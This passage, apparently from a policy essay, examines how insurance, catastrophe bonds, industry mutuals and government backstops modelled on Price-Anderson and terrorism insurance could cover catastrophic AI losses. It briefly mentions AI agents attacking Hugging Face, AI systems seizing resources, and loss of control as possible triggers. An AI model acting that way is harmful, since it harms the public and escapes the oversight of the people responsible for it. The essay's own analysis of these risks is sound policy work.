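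Trout and colleagues cite a medical precedent, the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied insurers' files on old malpractice claims. Many patients had died or suffered brain damage because they could not breathe properly and nobody noticed in time. The findings supported new standards for monitoring patients' breathing and oxygen. The US Institute of Medicine reported in *To Err Is Human* (2000) that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from about 1 in 5,000 in the early 1980s to 1 in 200,000 or fewer. Robert Lagasse, in *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?* (2002), put the later rate closer to 1 in 13,000, which would make the improvement far smaller.

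Better drugs and training probably helped as well, and doctors, not insurers, analysed the claims. The project still shows that insurers' records can reveal a preventable cause of death. But it needed thousands of similar accidents, and there will not be that many similar AI catastrophes to study.

Trout's main example is nuclear power. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged the reputation of every American operator, so the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and grade one another's plants. They also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. An operator must belong to the Institute to buy a NEIL policy, and the Institute's inspections affect its premium. The Institute once forced out two top executives of a plant's owner by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator.

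This is strong evidence that companies can police one another, but weaker evidence that insurance makes them do so. A pool of ordinary insurers covered Three Mile Island for harm to the public, and the accident still happened. From 1975, operators also had to share the cost of a very large accident at any plant, yet they founded the Institute only after a meltdown at one of their plants. Trout concedes that sceptics have a point, though he thinks the history favours mutuals over insurers owned by outside investors. NEIL mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of replacement power, and operators have a stronger reason to protect their own reactors than AI developers have to protect strangers.

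Better measurements come from pollution insurance. A Michigan state fund used to pay for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks. When it stopped, tank owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for tanks that were likely to leak. Yin, Kunreuther and White found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%. But they compared private insurance with a public fund that ignored differences in risk, rather than with no insurance. Trout cites other research in which insurance for frequent, minor pollution had little effect or made firms more careless. He concludes that insurance does more to prevent rare and serious pollution.

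### The record of cyber insurance

The Michigan insurers could check a tank's age and construction, but cyber insurers have to judge thousands of settings on a customer's computers, and both the customer and attackers keep changing them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers have done little to reduce risk in more than two decades, and that AI insurers will probably do no better.

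Cyber insurers lacked data from the start, because companies usually had to report only thefts of personal information and kept quiet about other attacks. Even good records went out of date as attackers changed their methods. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Cyber insurers also struggle to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most send a questionnaire, which might ask whether a company uses encryption but not whether it does so properly. A more thorough inspection could drive the customer to a competitor. Insurers therefore base premiums mostly on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spends more on security may get no discount. Insurers also don't know which safeguards work best. The lawyers they supply after an attack sometimes discourage investigators from recording what went wrong, because people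 harmed by the attack could use the record in court.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives cyber insurers more credit, saying their caution helped make multi-factor authentication standard, so a stolen password alone no longer lets a thief in. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require it but doubt that questionnaires show how well customers have installed it. Both accounts fit Trout's prediction that insurers can enforce a crude minimum but offer little reward for doing better.

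Trout also points out that cyber insurers have priced their business well overall. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, American cyber insurers' claims came to only about 32% of their premiums. This shows that insurers can profit from a risk, but not that they reduce it. Trout replies that even a premium based on revenue makes a dangerous business more expensive, which should lead companies to do less of it.

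Insurers do not seem much better prepared for AI. Trout and colleagues cite figures showing that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Even an AIUC employee, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, asks whether outside checks on AI will "devolve into box-ticking exercises".

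AI insurers have one advantage in that they can test a model directly instead of relying on a questionnaire. But testers cannot easily see how a developer guards its model weights, supervises its experiments or responds to warnings from staff. These are the precautions that matter most before release, and an insurer would need access to the company to check them.

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require incident reports, as California now does. They admit regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards to demand, but regulators can at least compel companies to disclose information. Schwarcz and Wolff think the United States lost about twenty years of data on cyberattacks by expecting insurers to collect it. A legislature that relied on insurers to regulate AI could repeat that mistake.

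### Compulsory insurance

A developer that underestimates a danger has little reason to insure against it, so Trout wants the law to require insurance. He warns that a badly designed requirement would achieve almost nothing. If every AI company had to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes and wait for claims before working out what to charge. The biggest developers could meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer that covers only its parent company and is unlikely to challenge it.

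Trout's preferred law would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophes, including attacks with weapons of mass destruction and failures of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer. The law would not allow captive insurers or exclusions for the named catastrophes. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few of them might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of such cover, at an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. He expects nobody to voluntarily offer cover much above $500 million.

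At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year. If a careful developer paid half as much as a careless one, it would save at most $100 million. Anthropic has $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within a year, so the discount would hardly influence its decisions, and the premium itself would do little to slow it down. Refusing cover would have a much greater effect, because an uninsured developer could not legally operate. The insurer would have the power of a licensing agency, and the government would have to make sure the insurer neither abused that power nor was too timid to use it.

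### A mutual owned by developers

If private insurers won't sell $2 billion of cover, a legislature has to find it elsewhere. Trout suggests encouraging frontier developers to form a mutual insurer, and threatening to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers don't. Trout and colleagues also list a developers' mutual as a possible way to cover societal-scale AI risks. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, who understand the technology better than any outside insurer. It would also return any surplus to its members, so they would all gain from research that prevented claims.

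With so few customers, an insurer can inspect each one more easily but has a harder time spreading losses. Suppose six developers each pay a mutual $150 million a year. A single $2 billion claim would consume more than two years of its $900 million in annual premiums. Members might have to contribute more after a disaster, which would give them a strong reason to watch one another. But expelling a reckless member would cost the mutual a sixth of its income and put a competitor out of business. The other members might expel a developer to get rid of a competitor, or keep a reckless one for fear of being expelled next.

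Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than it was for nuclear operators. In 1980 most American electric utilities had regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and details of a dangerous experiment might also reveal how to build a better model. An independent inspection team could keep such details from the other members, but developers would have to trust it with their most valuable secrets. Trout acknowledges that this trust would be hard to build, and that the developers' existing industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, is far from able to do the nuclear institute's job.

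A single mutual would at least end the competition that can weaken insurers' standards. In 1781 Franklin's fire insurer stopped covering houses with trees in front, because trees got in the way of fighting fires. Three years later a group of Philadelphians founded another insurer that would cover those houses. If AI insurers competed, developers that disliked a strict one would look for a more lenient one.

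But a monopoly can also weaken standards. In a negligence case, a court often compares a company's precautions with what is normal in its industry. If the mutual raised the normal level, members that fell short would become easier to sue, and the mutual would have to pay. So the mutual might discourage improvements that an individual developer wanted to make. Strict liability would remove this problem, because a developer would pay however common its precautions were, and Trout regards this as a further reason for it. Courts have not imposed strict liability on AI developers so far.

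### Which losses insurance can help to prevent

For ordinary claims, insurers can learn from frequent losses and require developers to pay part of each one, which limits moral hazard. But developers already have a reason to prevent common failures, which can drive away customers and bring bad publicity, so insurance may add little. Experience with cyber insurance suggests that AI insurance will mainly eliminate the most obvious carelessness.

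Insurance could help most in preventing accidents that cost between about $100 million and a few billion dollars. These are large enough to justify a thorough inspection and small enough for an insurer to pay. But insurance will only have this effect if the law requires developers to carry it, liability is clear and insurers are willing to refuse cover. Insurers currently have little reason to police frontier developers, because specialist policies have limits of $25–50 million and most catastrophes are excluded.

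An insurer's incentive to demand precautions fades quickly as potential losses rise above the policy limit. A 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss and a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss both cost society $10 million a year on average. An insurer with a $2 billion limit and no deductible would expect to pay $10 million a year for the first risk but only $20,000 for the second. It would willingly pay for an $8 million precaution against the smaller loss, but it has almost no financial reason to demand the same precaution against the larger one. Raising the limit to $20 billion would increase its expected payment for the larger loss to only $200,000 a year.

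An insurer might still reduce the largest dangers by accident. Better isolation of test systems could prevent both a $500 million break-in and a permanent loss of control, and the insurer would demand it to avoid paying for the break-in. Trout hopes for this effect. Like Weil's punitive damages, it depends on small and large disasters sharing causes. An insurer would never receive a claim for human extinction, so it has no financial reason to demand a precaution that prevents only extinction.

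## Who could pay for losses beyond the reach of private insurers?

Someone other than an insurer has to pay for losses above a few billion dollars. Investors, other frontier developers or the state could do so. Similar arrangements already exist for other disasters. Investors help cover losses from hurricanes, nuclear operators help pay for accidents at one another's reactors, and the US government helps cover losses from terrorism.

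### Catastrophe bonds

In the 1990s, after Hurricane Andrew, insurers began to pass some of their risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors earn a high return on such a bond but lose their principal if a defined disaster occurs. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds for AI risk.

Suppose a developer wants $100 million of protection. As the bond's sponsor, it sets up a separate legal entity that sells $100 million of bonds and keeps the money in safe assets as collateral. Each year the developer pays the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If the bond expires without a disaster, the investors get their money back. If a disaster sets off the bond's trigger, some or all of the collateral covers the damage, even if the developer is bankrupt.

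Reti and Weil calculate the coupon as

coupon = expected loss + (multiple × expected loss)

where the multiple is investors' reward for taking the risk. On existing bonds it has been roughly 2 to 5, and higher for new or poorly understood dangers. For AI they guess an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, so the coupon would be 10–14%, or $10–14 million a year for $100 million of protection. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350–500 million of bonds between them. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3–5 billion within years if regulators made the bonds compulsory.

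The payment trigger is the hardest part to write. A court's award of damages is an accurate trigger, but victims could wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a stated amount of resources, is faster but might have little to do with the harm. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the whole industry pass a threshold. Nobody would then have to prove which company was at fault, but careful developers would share the cost of losses caused by careless ones. Reti and Weil suggest a combination, in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it.

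The World Bank's 2017 pandemic bonds show how a badly chosen trigger can prevent or delay payment. An Ebola outbreak that began in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people had died in a second country. They paid about $196 million for Covid-19, but investors owed nothing until the end of March 2020, when the disease had already spread around the world. A trigger based on loss of control over AI would also be much harder to measure than one based on deaths.

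Outsiders could infer something about the risk from a bond's price, though not very precisely. If investors demanded a 12% coupon, they would be expecting to lose 4% a year if their multiple was 2, but only 2% if it was 5. Reti and Weil argue that it would also be informative if nobody would buy the bond at a plausible price, because that would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. But investors might also refuse because they distrusted the trigger, or because they didn't want to lose their principal on the same day as their technology shares crashed, which Reti and Weil acknowledge is likely. Investors could hedge by betting against those shares, but they would probably want a higher coupon to pay for it.

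Trout and colleagues, including Weil, point out that full collateral makes this protection expensive. An insurer needs about $190 million to back 1,000 independent $10 million policies, whereas bonds covering the same policies would need the full $10 billion. That disadvantage mostly disappears if one defect would hit every customer at once. So the bonds, though always expensive, suit AI catastrophes better than ordinary AI failures.

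Developers also know far more about their models than investors do, so someone still has to test the models and inspect the company before investors can price a bond. Trout and colleagues therefore conclude that bonds cannot replace standards and audits. In cyber insurance, where insurers have more experience, bonds provide only about 0.5% of the cover.

Reti and Weil would make the bond's coupon depend partly on an independent safety rating. If the worst-rated developer paid 4 percentage points more than the best, the difference on a $100 million bond would be $4 million a year. That is too little to change a frontier developer's plans, as is a discount on insurance. The published rating might influence developers more than the money would.

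### The Price-Anderson Act

The usual model for a scheme to cover AI losses is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which divides the cost of a reactor accident among insurers, the nuclear industry and the government.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | The plant's private insurers | $500 million |
| Second | The operators of all large US reactors | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
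| Third | The government, if Congress approves the money | Not fixed |

The figure for the second layer comes from the Congressional Research Service (2025), which counts 95 reactors. The layer has grown since 2018, when the Congressional Research Service (2018) reported $121.3 million for each of 102 reactors, or about $12.4 billion. Trout and colleagues' figure of about $13 billion also appears to be older. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives a combined total of more than $16 billion for the first two layers, probably because it includes the extra 5% that operators can owe for legal costs.

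Operators pay nothing into the second layer until losses from an accident exceed the first. They then pay in annual instalments, as the American Nuclear Society notes. The limit is about $25 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Collecting it all also depends on every operator still having the money. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* examined this risk in 2004, when limited liability companies, whose parent companies need not pay their debts, had begun to own reactors.

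The third layer is less certain than the other two. The Act caps what the operators owe at the total of the first two layers. Above that, Congress has promised to review the accident and do whatever it finds necessary to compensate the public, but it has set no money aside, so victims of a very large accident would depend on a vote in Congress for the rest of their compensation.

Critics call the cap a subsidy. The Clamshell Alliance, an anti-nuclear campaign group, argues in *Inadequate Accident Insurance* that investors would not have financed reactors without the cap and that the available money would not cover a serious accident. Trout and colleagues reply that the government has made a modest profit from the system, having charged operators fees and paid out little.

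Both can be right, because fire insurance is valuable even to a homeowner whose house has not burned down. If an accident cost $150 billion, roughly what Japan's government expects to spend on Fukushima, about $134 billion of that would be above the cap. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, free protection is worth $1.3 million per reactor a year. If the chance is 1 in a million, it is worth $134,000. Published estimates vary even more. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor a year in 1990, and the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008.

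AI resembles nuclear power in that a few companies could cause a rare and enormous loss, and an accident at one would damage the others' reputations. But an AI industry pool would have far fewer members. Six frontier developers would each have to contribute $2.5 billion to match the nuclear operators' $15 billion, and they would be paying for a competitor's mistake. The amount of fuel in a plant limits the harm from a reactor accident, whereas copies of a faulty model can cause harm in many countries at once. Radiation is also fairly easy to trace to a reactor, while experts might argue for years about whether an AI model caused a blackout.

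*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, proposes a Price-Anderson scheme for uses such as medical software and self-driving cars. These are the wrong risks to start with, because such accidents happen one at a time and often enough for private insurers to learn from them. The state would be taking over business that insurers can probably manage.

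### Terrorism insurance

Before the September 2001 attacks, American insurers generally covered terrorism in ordinary property policies without charging for it. This was silent cover, as most AI insurance is today. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, including $42 billion for destroyed property and $14 billion for loss of life. Most of the rest came from frightened consumers changing their behaviour.

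The reinsurers then left the market, and the insurers that relied on them followed, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Construction projects stopped because many bank loans required borrowers to have terrorism cover, which nobody would now sell. In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act to bring the insurers back.

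The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act created a backstop, a government promise to pay losses above a stated amount. InsureReinsure's *Congress moves to extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act until 2034* (2026) explains that insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, but businesses don't have to buy it. After an attack, the Treasury secretary decides whether to certify it as terrorism. If the secretary does, and the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from the year before, plus 20% of its losses above that. The government pays the other 80%, until total losses reach $100 billion.

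An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay its $200 million deductible and $100 million of the remaining $500 million. The government would pay the other $400 million. The government charges nothing in advance, but after all but the largest attacks, the Treasury must use a surcharge on business insurance to recover more than it spent on the industry's behalf.

Trout and colleagues nevertheless call the programme a "straight subsidy" and cite a 2011 paper by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky as evidence that it has caused moral hazard. An insurer that covers many buildings on the same street would normally worry about a single bomb destroying them all, but it has less reason to worry when it bears only 20 cents of each dollar of losses above its deductible. The insurer can take on too much risk without making an attack more likely, whereas free protection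 for AI developers could make a disaster more likely because they build the systems that cause the losses.

No one has ever claimed under the programme, and the Treasury has never certified an attack, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* reports that the House of Representatives added a deadline to a bill to renew the programme, requiring the Treasury to announce within 30 days that it was considering an event and to decide within another 90 whether to certify it.

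The federal terrorism insurance programme expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it to 2034, and the Senate unanimously passed its own extension on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The bills differ on some thresholds, so the two chambers still had to agree on one version. Senators had also offered theirs as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to APPA, a trade group for public power companies.

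Neither extension would cover many AI losses. The Act can cover a cyberattack only if people commit it to coerce the public or the government. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such aim, and an accidental failure wouldn't count either. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, makes a similar complaint about cyber risk in general and wants the Treasury to ask Congress for a separate cyber reinsurance programme. Such a programme might pay for some AI losses, because policyholders would file many of them as cyber claims.

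### Who would pay for a $100 billion loss

Suppose an AI model causes $100 billion of damage, and its developer has $50 billion that a court could make it pay. Today the developer might have $300 million of insurance. Under a scheme modelled on Price-Anderson, it would have $500 million of insurance and a $500 million catastrophe bond. Six developers, including the one responsible, would also share a $15 billion industry layer equally, and the government would pay the rest. The split depends heavily on whether the law also copies Price-Anderson's cap on liability.

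| Who pays | No scheme | Layers with a liability cap | Layers without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Bond investors | $0 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The responsible developer | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $50 billion |
| The other five developers | $0 | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| The government | $0 | $84 billion | $36.5 billion |
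| The victims | $49.7 billion | $0 | $0 |

Both versions of the scheme compensate the victims in full, but the cap moves $47.5 billion of the bill from the responsible developer to taxpayers. A cap made more sense in 1957, when the utilities were small compared with the damage a reactor could do. Anthropic could pay the whole $100 billion from its cash and short-term investments, at least if it paid this bill before its other commitments.

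The cap also makes the developer less careful. Suppose the chance of this disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year and a precaution costing $10 million a year would remove it. Without a scheme, the developer expects to lose $50 million a year, so it takes the precaution. With the cap, it expects to lose only $2.5 million a year, so it doesn't. The other five developers together expect to lose $12.5 million a year, so they have a reason to insist on the precaution, but only if they know about it and can act together.

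A scheme modelled on the terrorism programme would divide the losses differently, because it supports insurers rather than victims. If businesses had insured only $30 billion of the damage and the insurers' deductibles came to $10 billion, the insurers would pay $14 billion and the government $16 billion. Victims would have to sue the developer to recover the other $70 billion.

The US government could afford any of these amounts. Even $84 billion is only a little more than 1% of what it spends in a year. A $1 trillion loss would equal more than a tenth of a year's spending, and a loss that shut down much of the economy would also reduce the tax revenue available to pay for it.

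### Compulsory indemnity from the government

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout points out that a government cannot convincingly refuse to help after a disaster, so it is already an insurer of last resort, and it currently charges nothing. Under his compulsory scheme, a developer would pay a risk-based fee on each training run, and the government would pay for the developer's catastrophic losses. In the example with a cap, a fair fee would be one-thousandth of $84 billion, or $84 million a year. If the precaution reduced the fee to nothing, the developer would gladly spend $10 million on it.

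This works only if the fee reflects the risk. Nuclear operators paid fees based on their plants' maximum power output. Trout points out that this gave them no reason to run a plant more carefully once they had built it. Under his scheme, a government department would estimate what various disasters would cost. The experts surveyed about how likely those disasters are would include developers' staff, because they know things that officials don't.

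The rule that rewards them for surprisingly common answers is called the Bayesian Truth Serum. The psychologist Dražen Prelec devised it in 2004 for questions whose true answer nobody can check. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer then scores

ln(share of people who gave it ÷ share that people predicted)

where the predicted share is a kind of average of everyone's predictions. Suppose the survey asks whether a training run has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster within a year. Thirty per cent of the experts say yes, but the average prediction was 20%. Yes scores ln(30 ÷ 20), or 0.41, and no scores ln(70 ÷ 80), or −0.13. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

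People expect honest answers to score best because they treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An engineer who has seen a worrying test result will assume that some colleagues have seen similar ones, and might expect 35% to say "yes". She knows that people who have seen nothing worrying will predict a lower figure, perhaps 15%. She therefore expects people to underestimate how many will say "yes", which would make it the best-scoring answer. Someone who has seen only reassuring results can reason the same way about "no".

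A developer has a reason to understate the risk, since a low estimate reduces its fee. Trout would either make the rewards for honesty very large or ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. In the second case, a developer could still exaggerate the danger to raise its competitors' fees. Trout uses this rivalry to discourage developers from colluding to understate the risk, and he relies on a large majority of independent experts to keep developers from skewing the overall result. He would also fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

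The method has two weaknesses that are harder to fix. It works only if people base their predictions on what they privately know, so Trout would bar participants from surveying experts shortly beforehand. But AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute already publish such surveys, so anyone could predict that many researchers will say 10%. The method also rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so if most experts share a mistaken belief, it will pay them for reporting it. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

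He would spend the fees on safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add money by a formula called quadratic financing:

total funding = (√a + √b + √c + …)²

where a, b and c are the contributions of different developers. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the project receives $4 million and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, it receives $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. The formula favours research that helps the whole industry, which each developer would otherwise leave to the others. With only about six developers, however, it would be easy for them to trade contributions, or for one to pose as several through subsidiaries. Trout's plan includes defences against both.

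Money that goes to researchers is not available for victims, so after a disaster the government would have to borrow or raise taxes to pay them as promised. The fee is mainly a tax on dangerous training runs, as Trout suggests, and it is useful because of what developers do to reduce it.

### A backstop drafted now and activated later

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but to activate it only once there are better data on AI losses. It prefers the layered structure of Price-Anderson to the terrorism programme, because insurers and developers would pay before the government did. The law would define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the total loss must be and who certifies it. Otherwise, CSIS warns, litigation over the trigger could take up the backstop's first decade, as happened on a smaller scale with Merck's claim for the NotPetya attack.

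Before that, the government would collect reports of AI incidents and map which losses insurers now exclude. CSIS thinks Congress cannot design a backstop responsibly without this information. But incident reports give little help in estimating the odds of a catastrophe, and if Congress waited for data on one, it would create the backstop only after the loss the backstop was meant to cover. Trout's survey can produce an estimate right away, but nobody can check it.

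The two proposals could be combined. Congress could write the layers and the trigger into law now, and use expert estimates to set a provisional fee until better evidence arrived. A fee would also fix a weakness in CSIS's plan. CSIS argues that if AI turns out to be easy to insure, the backstop will never trigger and will cost nothing. But companies may take more risks as soon as they expect the government to pay, which could add to losses even if the backstop never triggers.

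The British government charges for backing terrorism insurance. Insurers set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings had driven reinsurers out of the market. Its members pay premiums into a common fund, and the fund pays the Treasury for guaranteeing it. Pool Re has paid for several bombings without using taxpayers' money, and since 2018 it has also covered physical damage from cyberterrorism.

No such plan appeared to have official support in Washington when CSIS published its report in the summer of 2026. CSIS wrote that the federal government had not said whether it wanted AI insurance to expand or contract. China has chosen to expand it, assigning the task to four ministries and building a national reserve for AI risks with help from state-controlled insurers. That may speed up the use of AI, but a state that owns the insurers and wants rapid adoption may be reluctant to let them refuse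 a dangerous customer.

### The case against a backstop

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", as quoted by CSIS. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a specialised market to grow as it did for cyberattacks. If they are right, a backstop would take over risks that private insurers would have covered anyway, and insurers would have less reason to learn how to price them. Their argument is convincing for ordinary claims but weaker for a $100 billion loss, because after more than two decades cyber insurers still exclude failures of the public power grid.

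A backstop can also make a dangerous technology look cheaper than it is. If no insurer will cover a model at a price its developer is willing to pay, that may be a sign that the developer shouldn't release it. Cheap public cover would remove that warning. A risk-based fee would keep it, but developers would lobby for a low fee, and a government that wanted to stay ahead of China might agree.

Governments also tend to extend temporary support. Congress meant Price-Anderson to run for ten years, but in 2024 it extended the Act to 2065. It has renewed the terrorism programme four times, although terrorism insurance is now widely available. Trout wants his scheme to expire or to shift more of the cost to developers over time, but Congress could postpone its expiry, as it did for the other two programmes.

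Yet refusing to create a backstop does not remove the moral hazard. If a failed model shut down hospitals and banks, the government would almost certainly pay for part of the damage, and developers know it. Without a scheme, they get that protection free and without conditions. Trout and colleagues argue that a government that promises support openly can ask for better security, more transparency or a fee in return. It could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private evaluator could produce. An explicit backstop therefore makes sense only if developers pay for it and it doesn't limit what they owe, and one that failed both conditions would probably be worse than none.

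### Extinction

None of these schemes could compensate anyone for human extinction. Trout notes that governments are as judgment-proof as companies in that case, and there would be no victims left to pay. The schemes can only influence what developers do beforehand.

Most of these arrangements would do little to reduce the risk of human extinction. Investors in a catastrophe bond would lose nothing extra if everyone died, so the bond's coupon would not include that risk. Developers would also never have to pay into an industry pool after an extinction. Reti and Weil expect their safety rating to reduce the danger of extinction as well, but it would do so only if the same precautions worked against both extinction and smaller disasters.

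Trout's fee is different because a developer pays it before anything happens. If the government valued humanity at Posner's $600 trillion, the fee for a training run with a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction would be $600 million. At 1 in 10,000 it would be $60 billion, and at 1% it would be $6 trillion, several times what Anthropic was worth when it went public. Many AI researchers put the chance of extinction from AI as a whole above 1%. If a tenth of that risk came from one training run, the fee would amount to a ban, and the government would have to defend its risk estimate as it would defend a ban.

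A government can set conditions on its backstop without such an estimate. It could refuse to indemnify any developer that fails to isolate its test systems or protect its model weights. A developer that wanted protection against a $100 billion lawsuit would then have to take precautions that might also prevent a loss nobody could sue over.
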